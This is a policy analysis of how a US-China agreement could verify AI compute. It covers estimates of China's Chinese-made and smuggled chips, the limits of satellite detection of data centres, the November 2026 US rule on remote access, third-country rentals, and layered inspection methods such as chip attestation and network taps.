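Together they equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The share is at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The estimate depends on several guesses about Chinese companies. For example, Epoch AI assumes that Changxin's output of wafers for high-bandwidth memory will rise from 5,000 to 30,000 a month during 2026 and that Huawei will get three-quarters of it. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips supports the total. But Huawei expects only about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Across 1.5 million chips,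 that is $8,000 each, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The 950PR and the 910C may be much cheaper, or Huawei may not be paid for all the chips within the year, but the production estimate could also be too high.

Foreign records could narrow the estimate for older Ascends. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the American controls of December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. The sellers should know how many stacks they delivered. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Apart from smuggled parts, later Ascends will have to use components from Chinese suppliers, whose records only Beijing can open.

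ChinaTalk has counted the chips sold by Chinese makers other than Huawei, though some of its figures stop in mid-2025. It attributes 470,000 chips to Alibaba's T-Head, 200,000 to Baidu's Kunlunxin, 170,000 to Cambricon and 160,000 to Hygon. These four and five smaller companies had sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but their chips equal only about 204,000 H100s, compared with about 700,000 for Huawei's. ChinaTalk estimates the total for all Chinese makers at 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It warns that no one has independently shown that the chips reach their advertised speed.

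The Chinese government has apparently published its own total. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article links to an official speech and says the speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total would equal about 1.6 million H100s. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. But the comment doesn't give the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so if officials used that format, the total would equal only about 800,000 H100s. A declaration under an agreement would have to list chip models and quantities to avoid this ambiguity.

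### Evidence of smuggled chips

Smuggled accelerators are harder to count than Chinese-made ones because smugglers have reason to hide the records. Beijing may not have a full list either, since selling these chips is not a crime in China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It uses two methods. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporting allege were diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then raises it to account for undetected cases. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

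Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. In the first, the US Justice Department has accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that reached China, but also alleges that most of the servers went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia has stopped supplying. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections found equipment equal to about 86,000. Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

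Smaller cases can be better documented. A plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global supports the figure of 1,776 H100s reaching China. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, which had gone partly through a Taiwanese server trader on the list of approved buyers.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 per cent of it, most likely about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either crime. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when news of the Supermicro case came out. The similarity between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals is weaker support than it appears, because both built on the same earlier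 work by the think tank CNAS (2025), which had put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips.

Customs records are a more independent source. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian officials and importers then declared the goods in China. But trade statistics also often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

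Smuggling may also explain why Epoch AI's estimates of China's share differ. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China seem to cover only legal imports and domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled chips raises China's share of the world total from under 6 per cent to about 9 per cent. Epoch AI's newer estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs and production data, is about 10 per cent for China and 72 per cent for the United States.

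### Tenders and network scans

Chinese buyers often name restricted chips in public documents. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and in November 2026 it reported projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia processors. NDTV carried the report as *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*. The sum includes buildings and power systems, and it combines plans and signed contracts with finished installations, so it can't be converted into a number of chips.

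A procurement notice shows that a buyer specified certain chips, but the supplier may never deliver them. In Gansu province, a local company awarded a 1.16 billion yuan construction contract in July for a centre meant to hold about 3,072 Nvidia processors, but the documents don't establish that any had arrived, according to Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion*. A project in Fujian was still looking for commercial partners.

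Even a delivered chip may have entered China legally. The city of Wuxi announced a working cluster of H800s in March 2025, but Nvidia could legally sell that model to China until October 2023. Similarly, Reuters could not determine whether the sellers in an earlier set of tenders in 2024 were using stock from before the ban, as Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове* reports.

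Rental contracts create a risk of double counting. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US export blacklist, bought two H200s in October 2026 and had also signed five contracts to rent restricted processors, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. Two of those contracts were for servers with eight H200s each. If another customer rented the same servers after the university's contracts ended, a researcher adding up tenders would count them again.

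Data that identifies a running chip is better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Lava identified the chips through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators use to monitor their servers. Outsiders can often reach the program over the internet, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. The technique also finds only careless operators, since a government hiding a data centre would disconnect the program or the whole site.

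Nvidia did not deny the finding but called diversion "insignificant", at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", and said that tens of millions of its processors were in service in approved countries. Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, and even half a per cent of 20 million chips is 100,000. That many undeclared H100s are enough for a very large training run, so they would matter for an agreement that limited training, though they may not matter much to the overall American lead in compute, which seems to be Nvidia's point.

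### How small a data centre can be and still be visible

An inspector who can't find chips through records can look for the buildings that hold them. Large sites are easy to recognise, even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images. Epoch judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because the structure was complete and the images showed coloured streaks over the cooling towers, which are a sign of spinning fans. Its analysts later looked for water vapour above the towers and cars outside. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, then the compute from the power and the likely chip models. By August 2026 the campus had three working buildings, 170 megawatts for computing equipment and computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

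Satellites cannot photograph the racks inside Huawei's buildings, so Epoch AI applies the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone, about 76 per cent. If the buildings' true rate were half that, they would hold half as many chips as estimated.

The method becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because smaller sites don't need unusual cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data centre can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

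In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, is ordinary for a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses. The inspector would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a state hiding a data centre could block. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the same state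 could close its airspace to them.

A lower limit therefore means looking for a fainter signal among many more buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a verification regime.

The amount of compute that fits under the 10-megawatt limit depends on the chips. The Horinger campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10-megawatt site full of the same Ascends would equal about 4,800 H100s. Newer American chips provide far more compute for the same power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation is 5.4 times as efficient as Blackwell, and even if the true gain is half that, a site too small for satellites to recognise could hold well over 10,000 H100-equivalents. The newest smuggled chips would therefore be the easiest to hide, as well as the worst documented.

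Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread one large training run over several data centres with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small sites. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to help. Although a smaller site has fewer employees who might talk, a network of small sites needs more employees.

### A worked baseline for China

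Suppose the two governments signed an agreement at the end of 2026 requiring inspectors to monitor every group of chips equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s. An American official estimating China's total beforehand might start with the following figures, in H100-equivalents.

| Chips in mainland China | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made, to about the end of 2025 | 560,000 | 1,100,000 | ChinaTalk |
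| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 | Assumed range around Epoch AI's 880,000 |
| Older American chips, bought legally | 395,000 | 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| H200s imported under licence in 2026 | 50,000 | 200,000 | Assumed |
| Smuggled, to the end of 2025 | 290,000 | 1,600,000 | Epoch AI |
| Total | 1,895,000 | 4,670,000 | |

The older American chips include about 1.5 million H20s, which convert to 224,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of the 499,000 for 650,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same peak speed. The low figure for H200s assumes that five companies received 10,000 each, and the high figure is the reported limit on Beijing's approvals.

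The table leaves out the H200s in storage in Hong Kong and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out chips smuggled in 2026 and chips made that year by Chinese companies other than Huawei, which would raise the total, and it does not subtract chips that have burned out, which would lower it. Official US figures may be no more certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) says the Chinese data in its chart of AI computing clusters should be treated as a lower bound.

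The high total exceeds the low one by about 2.8 million, or 277 times the limit. That difference overstates the uncertainty, since the five figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent, a rough way to combine them is to square the five gaps, add the squares and take the square root. This gives about 1.6 million, still enough for more than 150 groups of 10,000.

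Most of this gap exists because outsiders lack information, not necessarily because China is hiding chips. Nvidia's and AMD's sales records would remove nearly all the uncertainty about how many older American chips China bought, though not about where they are now. Access to the records of SMIC, Changxin and Huawei would do the same for Chinese chips, if the records hadn't been falsified. The gap of 1.3 million smuggled chips would remain because nobody has the records.

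Beijing could reduce that gap by letting companies declare smuggled chips without punishment. Companies would still worry that Washington would use the declarations to prosecute their suppliers or cut off repairs, so Washington would have to promise not to. That would be awkward for an administration that is prosecuting smugglers, but without the promise, companies would be least likely to declare the chips that are most useful for breaking the agreement.

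Even with a good declaration, inspectors could not enforce a 10,000-chip limit by subtracting the chips they had accounted for from the total. If China had 2.5 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would need to know the total to within 0.4 per cent to notice that 10,000 were missing. A limit of 100,000 would allow an error of 4 per cent, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with that many chips would be difficult to conceal.

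Beijing would have the same problem with a larger total. If 72 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count are in the United States, the American total is about 14.5 million, and a 1 per cent error would be 145,000 chips. The American total is easier to check because so few companies make and own the chips. But Chinese inspectors would need to see the accounts of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are in Taiwan and South Korea and would not be parties to a US-China agreement.

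## Third countries and competing technology blocs

Taiwan and South Korea matter to a US-China agreement because of their factories' records, and other countries matter because they house the chips. Chinese companies rent accelerators in data centres across South-East Asia, where neither the United States nor China can send inspectors without permission. Malaysia, the regional hub, has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

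### One data centre and four governments

Suppose a Singapore company owns 2,000 American-designed Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. It rents 1,200 H100s to a Chinese company and 800 newer B300s to European companies. The American, Malaysian, Singaporean and Chinese governments can each see only part of the arrangement.

| What an inspector wants to know | Who can check directly | What limits the check |
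|---|---|---|
| How many chips the Singapore company bought | The United States, from the seller's records; Singapore, from the buyer's | The company may have used resellers |
| Whether the chips are in the building | Malaysia | US officials need Malaysia's consent |
| Who owns the company | Singapore | The shareholders may be companies registered elsewhere |
| Who rents the chips | Singapore, from the owner's contracts; China, from the tenant's | The tenant may rent through an intermediary |
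| What the chips are computing | Malaysia, at the data centre; China, at the tenant's offices | Malaysia can measure power and network traffic but may be unable to read the work; China has no access to the chips |

Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. Companies in Singapore therefore have invoices for many chips that never entered the country.

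How the chips are used is harder to check. If Washington suspected the Chinese tenant of training a military model, it would have to ask Malaysia for access to the building and Singapore for the contract. It would also need Beijing's consent to question the tenant in China.

An agreement would have to specify which country a chip counts towards when its location, owner and user are in different countries. Suppose a Singaporean company owns H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese company. Counting the chips by location or owner would assign them to Malaysia or Singapore, neither of which is a party, so China could get around its own limit by renting. Counting them by user would prevent this, but a data centre can change tenants in an afternoon without moving any chips, so the count would soon be out of date. The most workable arrangement is probably to inspect chips where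 they are and count them towards whoever uses them. Malaysia would then have to admit inspectors, and its data centres would have to report their tenants.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Washington's new rule on renting chips applies according to the user's nationality. Accounts of it differ on some basic points, including when it took effect. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). The text followed on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* puts the effective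 date 90 days after publication. It seems to confuse that date with the 17 February 2027 deadline for data centres already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau. The rule treats companies from 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, in the same way.

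The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s or 223 B300s. By the arithmetic used earlier, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They would draw less than a megawatt, so the rule covers rentals far too small for a satellite to recognise.

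The bureau relies on paperwork to find them. A seller must collect the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

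A separate licence requirement depends on where the chips are going, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a licence to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They already needed one for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a new destination, but the rule's own summary names only the five. The Emirates may already have been among the 40.

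Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent don't need the licence for the five countries if the supplier files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required contents, including the recipient's ultimate parent, the destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American cloud companies are not exempt from the entire rule, contrary to some press accounts, because the requirement on renting to Chinese companies has no exception for American operators abroad.

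It has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media use to rank products and posts. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and the Chinese company may not use the chips for anything else. That last condition would be hard to check, because the same chip could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

In the example, the Chinese tenant's 1,200 H100s come to about 19 million units, so the Singapore company has to get a licence by 17 February or cut the rental to 757 chips. Moving half the chips to another site wouldn't help if the two sites worked as one, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Taking on a second Chinese tenant might help, depending on how the limit applies. The bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", but in WilmerHale's summary, it applies to the combined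 access of all covered companies. If the limit applies to each company separately, one data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of several unrelated Chinese companies without a licence.

The Singapore company would also need a licence to buy more Nvidia chips for its Malaysian site, even to serve its European customers, although an American competitor in the next building would not need one.

### Whether renting was already illegal

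The bureau claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. A rule from that year restricted chip exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau now says the rule always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company had bought them or used more than half of the data centre's compute. It tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice. WilmerHale quotes older guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the extra powers. The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate had not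 passed it by late November.

Requiring a licence to ship new chips to a data centre is ordinary export control, but requiring one to keep renting out chips that arrived years ago may go beyond the statute. If a court ruled that it did, the bureau could still withhold future chips from the operator, which is already the penalty under the rule.

### Nvidia's limit and the buyers in California

Nvidia had set its own limit before the rule came out. Reports put the limit at about half but differ on what it measured. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites CNBC as saying that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rented more than 50 per cent of their processors to Chinese companies. Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) describes a requirement that 51 per cent of revenue come from outside China.

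In the example, the Chinese company rents 60 per cent of the chips, so the Singapore company fails a test based on chips. If a B300 rents for twice as much as an H100, the Chinese company provides only 43 per cent of the revenue, and the Singapore company passes a test based on revenue. It also passes the bureau's older test, which is based on compute, because the B300s are so much faster that the Chinese company has only 31 per cent of the total. A data centre could get below either percentage limit by adding other customers, without taking any chips away from the Chinese one. The new rule's fixed threshold prevents that.

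Sellers of Nvidia's chips have since gone further than either Nvidia or the government. They have told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers entirely if they want more chips, according to Singh, and some are looking for new buyers for processors meant for data centres with Chinese tenants.

None of this applies to data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not left the country. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported on 25 November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners, which could give China access to the chips. This is an obvious gap in export control but a minor problem for verification, since US officials can demand the companies' records and visit their data centres without asking another government.

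### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Wong said on 17 November that Singapore's government knew exactly how data centres there used their chips and could facilitate US checks. It had already facilitated an on-site check at Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but its government said it did not "condone" companies using a connection with Singapore to evade them (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI did little to assist Singapore's own investigations despite repeated requests.

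Malaysia has more to lose. Data centres and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimates the rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. Malaysia has promised to comply and to tell operators not to serve companies that Washington has blacklisted. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

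Those disclosures are close to what a US-China agreement would need from Malaysia. But Malaysia is tightening its controls under American pressure, and Beijing would have no reason to trust records collected to keep chips away from Chinese companies. Malaysia could make the records useful to both sides by giving both governments the same ones, if Washington would accept that. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and stricter licensing, but there is no comparable reward for a country that keeps neutral records.

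### The American-led bloc

The United States also wants other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips, servers, models, applications and security. In December 2025, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and several other countries joined the United States in signing the Pax Silica declaration, which promises cooperation on supply chains from minerals to data centres. The declaration is a statement of intent and gives its members no power to inspect each other's chips. Less than a year after Singapore signed it, the United States put Singapore on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

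Export control is the part of the bloc that clearly operates, and Congress may soon extend it. The MATCH Act, as introduced in 2026, would press allied governments to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own law to their companies. The main targets are the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron and Nikon. The Dutch already block exports of ASML's EUV machines to China, so the dispute is mostly about older lithography machines, which SMIC uses to make Huawei's processors.

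A related amendment from June 2026 gives the reasoning, describing the equipment and software for advanced chips as an advantage that the United States shares with its allies (House Rules Committee, 2026). The United States also needs their cooperation, because Dutch and Japanese companies could take the sales if it imposed a ban alone. On 4 December the MATCH Act was still part of an unpublished defence bill, so ASML and its competitors could not know what the final version would require.

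### The Chinese-led bloc

China has made the most progress on software. Developers usually write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which doesn't run on Huawei's chips. Huawei's alternative is CANN, and in August 2025 the company said it would release the code for anyone to use. Chinese developers are using it to train models. Zhipu, for example, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, though training an image model is much easier than training a leading language model.

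China's chip exports are at a much earlier stage than America's. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement about a day later. Huawei's shortage of memory is probably a bigger obstacle to exports than American pressure. While the company can't meet demand at home, it has little reason to send many Ascends abroad.

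In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal emphasised common rules and access to AI for developing countries. The organisation might eventually employ inspectors, but the United States is very unlikely to accept inspections run from Shanghai, just as China is very unlikely to accept inspections by the US Commerce Department.

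The two blocs are at different stages. Each has restrictions in place on the other, and China has working software, but the packages and institutions meant to attract other countries are mostly still plans.

### How fragmentation makes checking harder

The most direct loss for verification is suppliers that both sides use. Records from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could help an inspector count older Ascends, but not newer ones made entirely from Chinese parts. The November rule adds to this loss by making it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. The MATCH Act could remove another source of information. ASML and Tokyo Electron know which machines they have sold to SMIC, and analysts can use that to estimate how many wafers SMIC can process. If Chinese toolmakers replace them, the sales information will be in China too.

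Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are also easier to monitor than the Chinese chips that may replace them. When a Chinese company uses H100s in Malaysia, Nvidia has a record of the sale, and Malaysia can send someone to count the chips. If the company moves its work to Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, outsiders have only satellite images to go on.

Security features will diverge as well. An inspector who accepted Nvidia's attestation would still have to examine a Chinese system with different secret keys and flaws. Every security update on either side might require another examination. An inspector using American hardware to repeat a Chinese company's training run would first have to translate the software, and small differences in rounding could make an honestly reported result look wrong.

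The two governments also disagree on which chips matter. American rules classify chips mainly by performance, while China's suspended controls of October 2025 single out the manufacture of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes most phone processors. The United States can also change how it treats a given chip quickly, as it did when the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026. An agreement would need its own list of chips, because one that borrowed either country's trade rules would change whenever that country's trade policy did.

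Third countries would find it harder to help both sides. Washington has warned about using Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Malaysian operator that ran both Nvidia and Ascend chips would risk losing its American supply. Most operators would choose one supplier, and their governments would get used to working with only one set of inspectors.

### How it could make checking easier

The first argument for fragmentation is that it could reduce smuggling, which leaves chips in China that neither government can count. If Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough, few Chinese companies would pay smugglers for American ones. Beijing would then have records of nearly every new accelerator in the country, because Chinese companies would have designed, made, sold and installed it.

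Responsibility would also be clearer. In the Malaysian example, each of four governments can blame another for an unexplained chip. If inspectors found an undeclared data hall of Ascend chips in Gansu, Beijing could not plausibly blame a careless company in Singapore.

The American and Soviet missile industries were completely separate, but this did not prevent verification. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, where they monitored what left the gates. Missiles leaving a factory are much easier to see than trays of chips, but the treaty shows that inspectors can work without a shared supplier if each side lets the other monitor its plants.

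Separate hardware would also reduce suspicion of backdoors, but not of cheating. Beijing might accept a reporting function in an Ascend chip that it would never accept in an H200, because a Chinese company would have built the Ascend. But an American inspector would then have to trust a reading from a chip designed by the country under inspection, so both sides would still need inspection equipment that neither controls alone.

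### What would settle the question

The disagreement depends on how precisely outsiders can estimate China's stock of domestic chips. In the baseline above, the estimates for Chinese-made accelerators run from about 1.2 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, a gap of 1.1 million. The gap for smuggled chips is 1.3 million. If smuggling stopped and China's stock of domestic chips tripled, but outsiders' estimates became no more precise, fragmentation would make the count much worse. The gap for domestic chips would grow to about 3.3 million, and the chips already smuggled would still be missing from the records.

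The same growth would do little harm if Beijing gave inspectors the production records of SMIC, Changxin and Huawei and let them check the factories, because almost all new Chinese compute would come from a few known companies. China's willingness to open even one factory, perhaps in exchange for access to an American company's records, would therefore be the strongest evidence for the optimistic view. Without that willingness, Beijing's clearer responsibility for the chips is of limited use, because nobody else could count them.

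Prices would provide evidence about smuggling. If the premium Chinese buyers pay for smuggled Blackwell servers disappeared while American controls stayed in place, Chinese chips would probably be replacing smuggled ones. If the premium rose, smugglers would still be connecting the two supply chains, even though they were formally separate.

The February deadline will provide an earlier test. By then, data centres with large Chinese tenants will have applied for licences, dropped the tenants or hidden them. Licence applications would give the US government its first official record of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If few operators apply but the data centres' chips stay in use, the next step would be to check who the new tenants are.

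## Checking how declared chips are used without exposing secrets

An inspector who knows where a data centre's chips are and who rents them still doesn't know what they are computing. If an agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, the inspector has to find out whether the data centre is carrying one out. The host won't want to open its computers to a rival, because the computers may hold a company's best model, the data and methods behind it, customers' conversations or military work.

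Most proposals therefore let the inspector ask narrow questions and get very short answers. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, or 8 trillion bits. A test that returns "yes" or "no" reveals one bit, so even a million such tests would reveal only a tiny fraction of the model. A single answer could still reveal something valuable, such as whether a company uses a particular training method, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on the kinds of questions allowed.

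At a known data centre, the inspector needs to confirm that the host did the work it declared, that this work complied with the agreement, and that the chips did no other large job. A host that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues recommend verifying each point in several independent ways and propose six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it measures | What the host discloses | What must be trusted | Readiness |
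|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Which program a chip runs, on which model and data | Signed certificates or test results | The chip's design, its manufacture and its secret key | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Off-chip network tap (and analysis) | Data passing between chips or servers | Samples or fingerprints of the traffic | The tap, and the absence of other connections | Designs exist, but part of the analysis is unsolved |
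| Off-chip analog sensors (and analysis) | Power use and other physical signals; repeats of declared work | Sensor readings; records of the work, inside a secured facility | The sensors and the secured facility | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Narrow facts about violations | Employees' knowledge and willingness to talk | Usable now, with uncertain results |
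| Interviews of personnel | Whether employees' answers fit the declaration | Answers to agreed questions | Accomplices' inability to lie consistently | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence activities | Informants' reports, intercepted messages, computer records | Nothing voluntarily | The inspecting state's own agencies | In use, but hard to show to others |

### Attestation by the chips

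The chips themselves are the most direct source of information about the work they do. Two security features, used together, would let them report it. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have read, and the hardware runs the program without revealing either party's data to the other.

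1. The host loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in the chips' memory the model and data will be.
2. The approved system software compares the declaration with what the program actually does.
3. The chip signs a certificate that links the resulting model to the code and data that produced it.
4. The inspector checks the signature and can run further tests under Confidential Computing, so that only the results come out.

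Because the host could delete an inconvenient certificate, the chip would also keep a count that the host can't alter. If the chip has signed 412 certificates and the host hands over 411, the inspector knows that one is missing.

Parts of this already exist. In a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations. Comparing the declaration with the program is much harder, because a dishonest host could disguise which numbers in memory are the model's weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that separate secure processors issue similar "receipts". It describes extra computation hidden in a job's inputs as an open problem.

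The hardware also isn't secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections, and a government would have far more resources. An inspector can't rely on fixing the chips later, because many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

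### Monitoring network traffic

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. A network tap copies some of this traffic so that secured machines can compare it with the declared work.

A tap's location determines how much data it can capture. Links between individual chips carry about a terabyte a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the system, including Nvidia's proprietary NVLink connections. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and are easier to tap, but a tap there would miss data that stays inside a server. Even at that lower rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples.

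Baker and colleagues say that showing from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is "an unsolved problem". Encryption makes this harder, because a tap can't read encrypted traffic. The host would have to give the keys to a secured machine or stop using Confidential Computing during normal work, and the second option would weaken the chips' own attestation.

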